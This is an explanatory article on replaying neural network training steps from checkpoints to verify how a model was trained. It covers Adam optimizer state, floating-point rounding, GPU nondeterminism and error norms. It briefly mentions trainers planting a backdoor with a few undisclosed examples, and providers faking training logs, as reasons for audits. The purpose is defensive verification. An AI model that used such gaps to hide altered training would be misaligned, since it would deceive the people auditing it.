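# Reproducing a neural network training step: how the error is measured and why retraining from checkpoints drifts

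## What a training step is and what must be saved to run it again

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections, called training steps, each computed from a small portion of the training data. The trainer periodically saves the state of the process as a checkpoint. Anyone who has a checkpoint, the data and the settings can replay the next steps, which means running them again, and compare the resulting weights with those in the next checkpoint. The distance between the two sets of weights is the reproduction error.

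A verifier, someone who checks a claim about how a model was produced, wants the reproduction error to be small when the trainer's account is true and large when it is false. Before considering what tolerance to allow, the verifier needs to know whether the trainer saved enough to make the replay possible.

### The step itself

A step begins with a batch, a small set of training examples. The network makes predictions for the batch, and a loss function measures how wrong they are as a single number, the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. Moving each weight slightly against its slope lowers the loss on that batch. The learning rate sets how far each weight moves.

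The simplest rule for doing this is stochastic gradient descent. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, use it to define training in their scheme of that name, in which a trainer saves checkpoints and a verifier replays some of the steps between them. In slightly adapted notation:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, $\eta$ for the learning rate, and $g_t$ for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, taken at the old weights $w_{t-1}$. The formula uses nothing from earlier steps except these old weights, so a trainer who uses this rule with a fixed learning rate needs to save little more than the weights and a note of which examples come next.

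Large language models usually train with Adam or a close relative of it, and Adam has a memory. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, give the rule, which applies to each weight separately:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t} \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t} \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

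The quantity $m$ is a running average of the gradient, and $v$ is a running average of its square. The suggested settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The final formula divides the average gradient by its typical size (the root mean square). If recent batches all push a weight in the same direction, the ratio is near 1 and the weight moves by about the learning rate. The weight barely moves if the gradient keeps changing sign, because the positive and negative values cancel in the numerator.

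The two quantities with hats correct for the fact that both averages start at zero and are therefore too low early on. After one step, $v$ holds only a thousandth of the squared gradient, and dividing by $1-\beta_2^1 = 0.001$ restores it. The correction fades as the step counter $t$ grows, so the update depends on $t$ too. AdamW, the common variant, also shrinks each weight slightly at every step and keeps the same averages and counter between steps.

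So two runs with the same weights, batch and learning rate can still take different steps. Jia and colleagues say their record requires storing one set of weights per checkpoint, which is enough for the plain rule above. With Adam, a verifier needs two more numbers for every weight.

### Rounding, and what "exactly the same" can mean

Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round the result of nearly every operation to the nearest value the format can hold. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps about seven significant decimal digits. BF16 uses half the bits and covers the same range of magnitudes, but keeps only two or three digits. Between 1 and 2, its neighbouring values are 0.0078 apart. Developers like BF16 because it is fast and compact, and they often use both formats together. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion weights,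 trained so that outsiders could recheck any step of the main training run. Its training run stores the weights in BF16 and Adam's two averages in FP32. Each step does its arithmetic in FP32 and rounds the new weights to BF16 once at the end.

Rounding is a problem for a verifier because machines don't all round the same quantities at the same moments. Donaghy and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits each time on the same machine with the same software. It is bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware, such as an NVIDIA GPU and an ordinary processor. A run can be deterministic on one GPU and still give different bits on another model of GPU.

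The terms for repeatable training are not settled. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chip maker's Primus training software, calls a run "reproducible" if, with fixed random seeds, it follows the same trajectory on the same hardware and software. It calls a run "bitwise-deterministic" only if the low-level routines also add numbers in a fixed order. According to the guide, full determinism generally requires the same number of GPUs, the same division of work among them and the same library versions. The trainer's deterministic software is therefore of limited use to a verifier who cannot get a matching machine.

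### Who reruns a step

The first use Jia and colleagues had in mind was settling ownership disputes, in which a model leaks or is copied and two parties both claim to have trained it. Only the party that trained the model produced the intermediate weights along the way, so an arbiter can ask for them, rerun parts of the training and check whether the claimed checkpoints follow from one another. The second use was checking training done on other people's machines, where the model's owner wants to know that the returned weights came from the assigned steps and not from a hardware fault or deception.

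*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) studies what can go wrong when a client pays a provider to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further on the client's data. The provider might skip steps, change the settings or invent the training log. The client receives a finished model and a plausible loss curve, but neither proves that the provider did the agreed training.

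Donaghy and colleagues want anyone to be able to audit a released model. A trainer who publishes the weights, data and recipe may still have used undisclosed data, and a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Such an audit is harder than settling an ownership dispute, because a trainer who added a few examples has a training history that is nearly all genuine, while a thief who never trained the model has to forge all of it.

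Engineers often rerun steps for reasons other than mistrust, such as finding out why a run went wrong or, as AMD's guide lists, checking that an optimisation left the results intact. Sometimes they go back to a checkpoint so that they can train differently from there. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team behind PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, saw roughly 20 sudden jumps in the loss. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had set off the jump. In the main run of *K2-Horizon* (2026), which produced a 375-billion-parameter model, 69% of such jumps in the first phase and 35% in the second are on branches the developers later discarded by resuming from an earlier checkpoint.

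An honest trainer's history contains rollbacks, abandoned branches and skipped batches, and the trainer has to record where they occurred. A verifier who replays straight through such a point, with the batches in their original order, will get weights that don't match the trainer's, even though the trainer did nothing wrong.

### What a complete checkpoint holds

Xia and colleagues list the weights being trained, both Adam averages, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the place in the data. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the checkpoint system used at ByteDance, gives almost the same list. There is little dispute about what to save, but the kind of failure varies greatly with which item is left out.

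A checkpoint that stores the weights only in a 16-bit format can be incomplete. ByteDance's list includes an FP32 copy of the weights, which records updates too small for a 16-bit format. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so an update of 0.00001 is lost to rounding. An FP32 copy keeps it, and a dozen such updates add up to one BF16 increment. A replay that starts from the 16-bit weights alone is missing these small updates. Donaghy and colleagues round the weights back to BF16 at every step, so their model has no FP32 copy to save.

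*DataStates-LLM* (2026) finds that optimizer state, which includes Adam's averages, makes up most of a checkpoint, and describes it as essential to a restart. In OPEN-1B, the 1.61 billion BF16 weights take about 3.2 gigabytes, and the two FP32 averages for each weight take about 12.9 gigabytes. Without the averages, the file is about a fifth of the size. It still works for anyone who only wants to use the model, so the omission is easy to miss.

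Experiments confirm that changing the averages alone affects later training. *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) swapped one average at a time between paired checkpoints with a common ancestor, leaving the weights and step counter unchanged. Swapping the gradient average hardly changed how the models responded to the next ten steps. Swapping the squared-gradient average did change their responses. In one comparison, over 40 pairs of runs, it moved the difference between the two models' responses from +0.0324 to −0.0141. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), which traces the effects of a faulty GPU, continued training from all eight combinations of healthy and faulty weights, gradient average and squared-gradient average. Every combination except the wholly healthy one changed the model's later predictions. Each time the prediction error fell slightly, so model quality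 does not show whether a replay started from the right state.

The schedule position determines the learning rate. OPEN-1B's rate climbs over 667 steps to a peak of 0.00045 and then declines to a tenth of that. If someone replayed one of the last steps with the schedule reset to its start, the rate would be 1/667 of the peak instead of a tenth, and the update would be about 67 times too small. Donaghy and colleagues tie the schedule to the amount of text consumed because the batch size changes twice during the run, so a verifier who calculated the position from the step number alone would get it wrong.

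Some training techniques use random numbers. Dropout, a common one, switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so a replay with a different random state trains different units. Saving the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, may not be enough. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each produce a different sequence from the same seed.

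If the replay starts from the wrong place in the data, it computes the gradient from the wrong examples, however precise the arithmetic. A single index is often not enough to identify the right place. ByteDance's data loader holds a buffer of text it has read but not yet assembled into a batch, so the checkpoint must include that buffer. OPEN-1B saves something similar, along with counts of the documents drawn from each source.

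Some runs have additional state to save. Mixed-precision training often multiplies the loss by a scaling factor to keep small gradients from vanishing, and skips a step when the scaled numbers overflow. The software adjusts this factor during training, and a replay with the wrong value might skip a different step or none. *CropCop* (2026), a report on a plant-disease classifier trained in time-limited sessions, describes saving this factor and records ten skipped steps, which left the optimizer's state unchanged. The developers also wrote checkpoints only between complete steps and fingerprinted the configuration, so that an interrupted session could not resume by "silently becoming a different experiment".

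### Adam restarted without its memory

The most common mistake in rerunning a training step is probably to load the weights but start a fresh optimizer. We can calculate how much harm this does directly from the formulas.

Suppose that, late in training, a weight has a saved average gradient of 0.0002 and the root mean square of its gradients is 0.01. Different batches push the weight in opposite directions, and their gradients nearly cancel out, leaving a small average in one direction. If the next batch also gives a gradient of 0.0002, the average stays the same, and the correct step moves the weight by 0.0002 / 0.01 = 0.02 times the learning rate.

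Now reset both averages and the counter. At the first step the bias correction turns $\hat m$ into the new gradient, 0.0002, and $\hat v$ into its square. The ratio is 1, whatever the size of the gradient, and the weight moves by the full learning rate. That is 50 times too far. Partial resets give other answers, again with Kingma and Ba's suggested settings and, for the saved counter, a value in the tens of thousands:

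| What the replay restores | First move, as a multiple of the learning rate | Relative to the correct move |
|---|---|---|
| Averages and counter | 0.02 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 50 |
| Counter only | 3.16 | 158 |
| Averages only | 0.006 | 0.32 |

The third row is the worst because, with the counter restored, the software applies no correction to the averages, even though they are nearly empty. Kingma and Ba give the same figure, $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$, as the upper limit on an Adam step, and they expect it only where a gradient has been zero at every step before the current one. Restoring only the counter has the same effect on all the weights at once. The ranking depends on the settings. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the value for OPEN-1B, restoring only the counter gives a step of 0.45 times the learning rate, which is less than a full reset gives.

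The factor of 50 also depends on the batch. A gradient of 0.01, which is more typical for this weight, would raise the average to 0.00118 and make the correct move 0.118 times the learning rate. After a full reset, the move would still equal the learning rate, about eight times too large. With either gradient, the restarted optimizer takes its direction from a single batch and moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the same amount, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$.

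In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in the third row in a different setting. They examined existing training methods that periodically delete some of a language model's weights and activate others. Under standard Adam, the newly active weights start with empty averages while the counter keeps running, and the loss jumped after each exchange. It did not jump when they only deleted weights, and the jumps shrank or disappeared when they preserved the averages for returning weights. Their own method suppresses the jumps by restarting the counter for each newly active weight and raising its learning rate gradually from zero. The evidence from ordinary restarts is more anecdotal. In a forum post, *Loss spike when resuming from FSDP SHARDED_STATE_DICT checkpoint (possible optimizer-state mismatch)*, a user describes a large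 jump in the loss on the first step after resuming, which went away with another checkpoint format. The user suspected the restored optimizer state or a mismatch of number formats, but did not establish which.

All of these are bookkeeping errors. They can be enormous, but saving the missing item and loading it back removes them completely. Donaghy and colleagues had to restart their run several times from earlier checkpoints, so some steps ran twice. They checked the restarts by comparing hashes of the repeated steps (a hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes).

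Saving everything a training step needs does not eliminate numerical differences. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) note in *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* that the same starting weights and order of batches can lead to vastly different final weights on different GPUs. Over six months at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 1,870 times when a resumed pre-training run had to distribute its checkpoint differently across GPUs. According to AMD, the new layout alone can change the numbers, even if the checkpoint is complete.

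Errors from incorrectly restored state and errors from rounding usually look different at the first replayed step. A reset optimizer moves nearly every weight by a full learning rate, while rounding starts in the last digits. A verifier has good reason to fix any errors in the restored state before choosing a tolerance, because a tolerance wide enough to accept a reset optimizer would also accept deliberate changes of the same size by the trainer.

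## Where two runs of the same step first differ

A verifier with a complete checkpoint, the right batch and the trainer's own code can replay one step and still get weights that differ from the trainer's in the last digits. Most of these differences arise because the result of a long sum depends on the reduction order, the order in which the machine adds the numbers.

### Adding three numbers

FP32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it can hold every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216. For a while above that, it can hold only the even ones. Now add 1 twice, with two different groupings:

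$$(2^{24}+1)+1 = 16{,}777{,}216 \qquad\qquad 2^{24}+(1+1) = 16{,}777{,}218$$

On the left, the first addition should give 16,777,217, which FP32 cannot represent. That number lies exactly midway between two adjacent FP32 values, and under the usual rule for ties it rounds to the one whose last binary digit is zero, here 16,777,216. Adding the other 1 gives 16,777,216 again for the same reason. On the right, the two ones are added first, and adding their sum to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,218, which FP32 can represent exactly.

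In ordinary mathematics, addition is associative, so regrouping the numbers never changes the sum. Computer addition is not associative, so regrouping can change the result, although swapping the two numbers within a single addition does not. Both answers above follow the rules of computer arithmetic, so if a verifier gets one and the trainer recorded the other, the mismatch is not evidence of cheating.

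The error in this example is about one part in eight million, but it can be as large as the answer itself when large terms cancel. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a study of the arithmetic inside NVIDIA's chips, gives a case in FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps about three decimal digits. Adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 from left to right gives 1. Adding the 1 to −65,504 first gives 0, because neighbouring FP16 values of that size are 32 apart and the sum rounds back to −65,504.

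Rounding the result to a shorter format hides many of these differences, but not all. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) add 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 in two orders in FP32 and then round to FP16. The sum falls almost exactly midway between two FP16 values, 23.375 and 23.390625, so the order of addition determines which one it rounds to. The rounded results differ by thousands of times more than the FP32 sums, which differ only in their last digits.

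### Why the order varies

A training step consists largely of long sums. Each number in the product of two matrices is a sum, often of thousands of terms. Attention, the part of a language model that lets each token (a word or piece of a word) draw on other tokens, sums over those tokens. The backward pass, which computes the gradient, contains more sums of both kinds, and the trainer also adds up the gradients from the whole batch. Adam's formulas treat each weight separately and contain no long sums.

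Adding 1,024 numbers one after another takes 1,023 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs until one total remains, takes the same number of additions but only ten rounds. GPUs have thousands of small processors that can add at the same time, so they use something closer to the second method. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, describe three levels of addition. Each thread, the smallest unit of work, adds the numbers it holds. The threads in each group then combine their totals, and finally the groups combine theirs. The number of threads and the share each one holds determine which numbers are added together first, so a programmer who adjusts them for speed can also change the bits of the result. Some speed settings don't affect the result, such as loading data further ahead of time, which changes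 when the numbers arrive but not the order in which the chip adds them.

The program that a GPU runs for one operation is called a kernel. Which causes matter to a verifier depends on what differs between the replay and the original run:

| Cause | Same machine, run twice | Same chips, new layout | Different hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors add to a shared total as they finish (atomic additions) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
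| One chip splits a sum into parts | Only if the parts combine in varying order | If the split changes | Yes |
| Software chooses the kernel automatically | If it times the options again | Yes | Yes |
| Several chips share the work | No | Yes | Not by itself |
| One rounding or two in a multiply-and-add | No | Only with a different kernel | Yes |
| Treatment of numbers near zero | No | No | Yes |
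| Rounding inside matrix units | No | No | Yes |
| Accuracy of functions such as the exponential | No | No | Yes |
| Random number generators | No | Sometimes | Yes |

### Differences on a single machine

An atomic addition lets many processors add to the same number in memory without overwriting one another's results. They add in the order they finish, which depends on small delays that vary from run to run.

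The best-known case is the backward pass of attention. Each token has a query, a list of numbers used to look up other tokens. The gradient for that query is a sum over all the tokens it looked up, and the chip spreads those tokens across its processors. In the fast version, each processor adds its share to the total as soon as it is ready, so the order can change between runs. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of the same backward pass on NVIDIA H800 GPUs. The largest deviation in the gradient averaged 0.00024 when every token could look at every other, and 0.00049 when tokens could look only at earlier ones, as in most language models. With a fixed order, the deviation was exactly zero. These deviations are absolute, so they show that identical passes differ, but not how large the difference is relative to the gradient.

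Such kernels rarely repeat their results exactly. *FoldAttention* (2026) tested attention kernels on many input shapes and found that those without a fixed order gave bitwise identical results on at most 8% of the shapes. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) found that variation in the operations of PyTorch, a common training library, is linked to their input parameters, so an operation that repeats exactly on one input may vary on another.

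*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of large language models, lists atomic additions in the attention backward pass as a source of variation. Another source is the model's experts, which are specialised sub-networks, only a few of which are used for each token. In the backward pass, processors on different chips send data to the same buffer and compete for places in it, so the order of the entries varies.

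DeepSeek's remaining example involves a matrix product with only 24 output columns. A GPU normally assigns each block of the output to one processor, which computes the whole sum for that block. If the output is too small to keep the chip busy, the software may split each sum into parts, a technique called split-K. The result varies from run to run unless the parts are added in a fixed order, and even then it can differ from the unsplit result. Qiang and colleagues note that large training batches usually produce enough output blocks to fill the chip, so most matrix products in training don't need split-K.

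The software's choice of kernel is harder for a verifier to see. An autotuner times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, and each version may add in a different order. If two versions are almost equally fast, a small fluctuation in timing could change which one it keeps from run to run. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses a kernel based on the dimensions of the problem, and according to Yang and colleagues, the arithmetic behind that choice is not fully public. Storing the same matrix in a different memory layout can also alter the sequence of operations on the same device, according to Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), whose *Verde* is a scheme for settling disputes between parties who ran the same training. Yang and colleagues add that some kernels reach their final form only when the driver loads them, so a driver update can change the bits of an unedited program.

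### Differences between layouts of one cluster

A large model trains on many chips at once, and a verifier rarely has as many. The division of work among the chips, the layout, determines where the long sums break. Trainers combine several ways of dividing the work:

- Data parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a copy of the model and part of the batch. Each copy sums the gradients from its own examples, and the copies then add their totals together.
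- Tensor parallelism divides individual matrices. If each chip holds some of the output columns, it computes complete results and no sum breaks. If each chip holds part of the input dimension, it has only a partial sum of every output, and the chips must add these together.
- Context parallelism divides a long text. Attention sums over the whole text, so each chip handles a stretch of it and merges its result with the others.

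*Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects of breaking a sum this way. The result can change with how the numbers are grouped, as in the addition of three numbers above, and with the format in which the chips hold their partial sums. Suppose one chip has a partial sum of 1.003 and another has −1. The total is 0.003, but if the first chip rounds its value to BF16 before sending it, 1.003 becomes 1 and the total is 0.

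In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, each chip typically adds the outputs of its own experts in FP32 and sends the total in BF16, so the placement of the experts determines which sums are rounded. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with its experts spread over two to eight chips, Zhu and colleagues found that the average error of the combined output was 1.25 to 1.44 times as large when each chip rounded its total as when the sum was rounded only once.

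The order of summation depends on more than the number of chips. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *CertiSum*, a method for making 4-bit training give identical bits everywhere, that the communication software chooses how to combine partial sums based on the message size, the number of GPUs and the wiring between them. Splitting the batch into a different number of portions that the chips process in turn also regroups the gradient sum. Replays can differ by more than rounding. Donaghy and colleagues warn that in conventional data loaders, the number of data-parallel workers affects the order of the batches, so a replay on fewer chips may train on different examples at a given step.

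Rhyner and colleagues isolated the effect of the layout by changing it mid-run. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in 40-step segments, starting on one GPU, then moving to four with data parallelism, then to several other layouts. With ordinary 4-bit arithmetic, the loss first differed from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at step 41, just after the first change. A control run that stopped and resumed at the same points but stayed on one GPU matched the uninterrupted run's losses to the last bit, so the checkpoints did not cause the difference.

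Over a longer run, a change of layout can produce as large a difference as a change of training software. *AutoParallel* (2026), which describes software that divides models among chips automatically, reports a test with Llama 3 8B on 32 GPUs. Two runs used the same software but different layouts, one with eight-way tensor parallelism and the other with four-way tensor and two-way context parallelism. Over the last 100 of 1,000 steps, their losses differed by 0.82% on average. Replacing the software while keeping the layout gave an average difference of 0.80%.

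### Two chips against four

In November 2026, Rhyner and colleagues published a comparison that shows how much the number format matters. They ran Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, using tensor parallelism to split the model over two GPUs in one run and four in the other. They kept everything else identical, and made the comparison in both BF16 and MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Before any training, they counted how often the model's most probable next token changed between the two layouts. Under MXFP4, 18 times more predictions changed than under BF16. They then trained the models and tracked the difference in loss. Repeating the two-GPU run reproduced the result bit for bit in each format, so the changes came from the layout and not from variation between runs.

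The count was taken before training, so it covers only the forward pass, with identical weights. A prediction changes only if the difference makes another token the most probable, so the count misses smaller effects, and the factor of 18 is not a ratio of reproduction errors. The factor also does not measure how common the changes are.

Another of their tests gives absolute numbers. They had a related Qwen model generate 64-token answers to 32 questions, and compared these with the answers from one GPU handling one question at a time. Answering four questions together on four GPUs changed all 32 answers under ordinary MXFP4 and seven under BF16. Answering four together on a single GPU changed one answer under MXFP4 and three under BF16. MXFP4 was more sensitive than BF16 when the work moved to several GPUs, but not in the batching test.

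Two features of the format could explain this. MXFP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of 32 numbers. With a scale of 1, a value just below 5 rounds to 4 and a value just above 5 rounds to 6, so a difference in the last digit of an earlier sum can become a difference of 2.

The scale can also depend on the layout. The largest number in a block sets the scale, and if each chip forms blocks from its own portion of a matrix, a new layout can group a number with different neighbours. For example, in a block whose largest value is 6, the scale is 1 and 2.6 rounds to 3. In a block whose largest value is 24, the scale is 4 and 2.6 rounds to 0.5 × 4, or 2. The chips then add different numbers, so no reduction order can make the results match. The factor of 18 does not distinguish between these two mechanisms.

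### What a fixed order leaves in place

Most training libraries have a deterministic mode that fixes the order of operations on a given machine. Srivastava and colleagues trained on three types of GPU with the same software version, random seed and deterministic settings, and the results still differed, partly because chips with different numbers of processors divide their sums differently. Arun and colleagues remove this cause by imposing one order on every device, but they point out that this works only if the hardware follows a single arithmetic standard. NVIDIA's GPUs generally follow the standard for FP32 but do so less consistently for FP16.

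**Multiply-and-add.** Hardware can compute $a \times b + c$ as one fused instruction that rounds once, or as a multiplication and an addition that each round. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and computes 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. Separate operations round this to 1.02 before subtracting and give 0, while the fused instruction gives 0.0001. Donaghy and colleagues explain that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, choose differently for different hardware. A new compiler version could also change the choice on the same chip.

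**Numbers near zero.** FP32 stores nonzero values smaller than about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$, called subnormals, with reduced precision. CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default, whereas Apple GPUs replace them with zero. Few gradients are that small, but Adam squares each gradient, and the square of $10^{-20}$ is subnormal. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ in the denominator, losing that square would hardly affect the update, but the saved averages would no longer match exactly.

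**Matrix units.** Modern GPUs do most of their arithmetic in circuits built for matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025), these circuits don't follow the usual floating-point standard, because rounding after every addition would take a lot of resources. They add several products at once, four on the V100 and eight on the A100, and round afterwards.

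Badash and colleagues worked out the details by feeding in carefully chosen numbers. NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, adds the running total and eight products, then adds eight more. The later Hopper generation adds the running total and all 16 products together, with one more bit of internal precision. Both cut off digits that don't fit. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) counts the bits differently but also reports one more bit for Hopper's H100 than for the A100.

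These designs can disagree even when given the same numbers in the same order. Suppose that the running total is zero, the first eight products include 1 and −1, one of the last eight is $2^{-28}$, and the rest are zero. On Ampere, the 1 and −1 cancel before the small product is added, so the answer is $2^{-28}$. On Hopper, the small product is aligned with the 1 and loses all its digits, even with Hopper's extra bit, so the answer is 0. The behaviour is still completely regular. Badash and colleagues wrote software models of the circuits that matched the hardware on all of 100,000 random matrix products, so the matrix units don't cause differences between two runs on the same type of chip.

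Results can differ more between chips from different manufacturers. Rhyner and colleagues trained the same Qwen model in MXFP4 on AMD's MI350X and NVIDIA's GB200, using each manufacturer's matrix library, suitable attention kernels, and identical definitions for the other operations. The losses differed from the first step. Over 200 steps, the median difference was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on computer code. On each platform, one GPU and four gave identical losses, because the four-GPU layout divided the outputs without splitting any sums. The layout therefore did not cause the difference between platforms, but the reduction order inside each chip might have, since the two platforms ran different kernels.

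**Mathematical functions.** Computers approximate functions such as the exponential, which attention uses. Zhu and colleagues note that different libraries guarantee different accuracy. *Testing GPU Numerics* (2024) traces one disagreement between NVIDIA and AMD GPUs to the function that computes the remainder of a division. Only one of ten random inputs to the test program exposed it, so a test on a few inputs could easily miss such a difference.

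**Random numbers.** The same seed gives different sequences on different platforms, and it can give different numbers even on one kind of chip. On an NVIDIA GPU, according to Donaghy and colleagues, the generator spreads its work over thousands of parallel lanes, and the number each lane draws depends on how the software divided the computation. A different division can therefore change which units dropout switches off, causing a far larger error than rounding would.

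### Which number differs first

A verifier can learn from where in a step two runs first differ. On one machine, the forward pass usually repeats exactly. Qiang and colleagues explain that its attention and normalisation sums normally stay within one block of threads, where the order of addition is fixed. The loss on the first replayed step should then match to the last bit, and the first difference should appear in the gradient.

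Changing the number of data-parallel copies can also leave the forward pass for each example unchanged, so the runs first differ when the copies add their gradients. Changing tensor or context parallelism can alter the forward pass, as it did in the comparison of two chips with four. On hardware from another manufacturer, the loss may differ immediately.

The verifier can use this to check the trainer's description of the hardware and layout. Suppose the verifier uses the same machine, software and layout that the trainer reported, but gets a different loss on the first step. Atomic additions in the backward pass cannot have caused the difference. The trainer's description may be wrong, though there could also be an innocent cause, such as an autotuner that picked another kernel.

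## How the difference is measured: norms and cosine distance

After a replay, the verifier has two lists of weights for the same checkpoint, the trainer's and the replay's. Subtracting one from the other gives a list of errors with one entry per weight. To check the errors against a tolerance, the verifier must reduce this list to a single number, or at most a few, and different ways of doing so can rank the same two lists of errors in opposite orders.

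### Three norms

Let $W$ be the recorded weights, $W'$ the replayed weights and $e = W' - W$ the error, with one entry $e_i$ for each of the $n$ weights. A norm is a measure of the length of such a list. Verifiers mostly use three:

$$\|e\|_1 = \sum_i |e_i| \qquad \|e\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2} \qquad \|e\|_\infty = \max_i |e_i|$$

The l1 norm adds up the sizes of all the errors. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to $n$. The l-infinity norm is the largest single error. For any list of errors,

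$$\|e\|_\infty \le \|e\|_2 \le \|e\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|e\|_2 \le n\,\|e\|_\infty$$

The l2 norm is at least as large as the l-infinity norm because its sum of squares includes the square of the largest error. The l1 norm is at least as large as the l2 norm because its square equals that same sum of squares plus nonnegative products. All three norms are equal when only one weight has an error, and the ratios between them are largest when every weight has an error of the same size.

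ResNet-20, a small image classifier that Jia and colleagues used in their experiments, has about 270,000 weights, and the square root of 270,000 is about 520. Consider two errors in such a model:

| Measure | Error of 0.0001 on every weight | Error of 0.052 on a single weight |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 27 | 0.052 |
| l2 | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| l-infinity | 0.0001 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights that differ | 270,000 | 1 |

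The error on every weight and the error on one weight have equal l2 norms, but the error on every weight is about 520 times as large by the l1 norm and about 520 times as small by the l-infinity norm. The l1 norm is therefore useful for detecting a slight shift across the whole model but poor for detecting an isolated change, while the reverse is true of the l-infinity norm.

Isolated errors can come from rounding as well as from tampering. If the trainer stores weights in BF16, rounding can make one weight differ by a whole BF16 increment between two honest runs while most of the others match exactly. The l-infinity norm is then relatively large even though nobody has tampered with the training.

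### Percentiles and gradients

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, a scheme for checking outsourced fine-tuning by replay, argue against relying on any single norm. They sort the absolute differences by size and record 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. Let $Q(u)$ be the size that a fraction $u$ of the differences do not exceed. For any $q \ge 1$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\|e\|_q^q = \int_0^1 Q(u)^q\,du$$

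A norm therefore gives only the area under the error's percentile curve, and very different curves can have the same area. In the ResNet-20 example, when the error is spread over every weight, the curve is 0.0001 at all percentiles. When the error is on one weight, the curve is zero up to the 98th percentile and reaches 0.052, the l-infinity norm, at the 100th.

Su and colleagues record a second profile of relative differences, dividing each difference by the larger of the two values. This makes changes in small entries easier to see, but can make harmless differences look serious. Badash and colleagues describe an operation that gives 0 on NVIDIA's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. The relative difference is 100%, although both chips worked correctly.

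Computing the percentiles on a matrix of 24.9 million entries took Su and colleagues 7.3 seconds per checked step, against 0.035 seconds for a random sample of 200,000 entries. At 99% confidence, each percentile estimated from the sample is within about half a percentage point of its true rank. But any particular entry has only a 0.8% chance of being in the sample, so sampling loses most of the sensitivity to isolated differences that was a reason for using percentiles.

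The profiles in *OVIG* compare gradients instead of weights. The verifier computes the gradient at the recorded weights and again at the replayed weights, using the same batch. The difference between the two gradients is the weight error multiplied by the average curvature of the loss between the two points. Curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights change. An error with an l2 norm of 0.052 changes the gradient by 5.2 along a direction with curvature 100, but by only 0.00052 along a direction with curvature 0.01. No norm of the weights accounts for curvature, though curvature largely determines how much the error affects further training.

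A gradient comparison, by contrast, can miss large changes in the weights. Weights that have moved a long way in a flat direction of the loss produce almost the same gradient on the test batch, which gives a dishonest trainer more room to alter them undetected. Su and colleagues therefore limit their claims to deviations that show up in the gradient. A verifier checking whether the recorded steps took place as described would still want to compare the weights.

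### Cosine distance

Cosine distance compares directions. Treat each list of weights as an arrow from the origin, with an angle $\theta$ between the two arrows:

$$d_{\cos}(W, W') = 1 - \cos\theta = 1 - \frac{W \cdot W'}{\|W\|_2\,\|W'\|_2}$$

The dot product $W \cdot W'$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite vectors.

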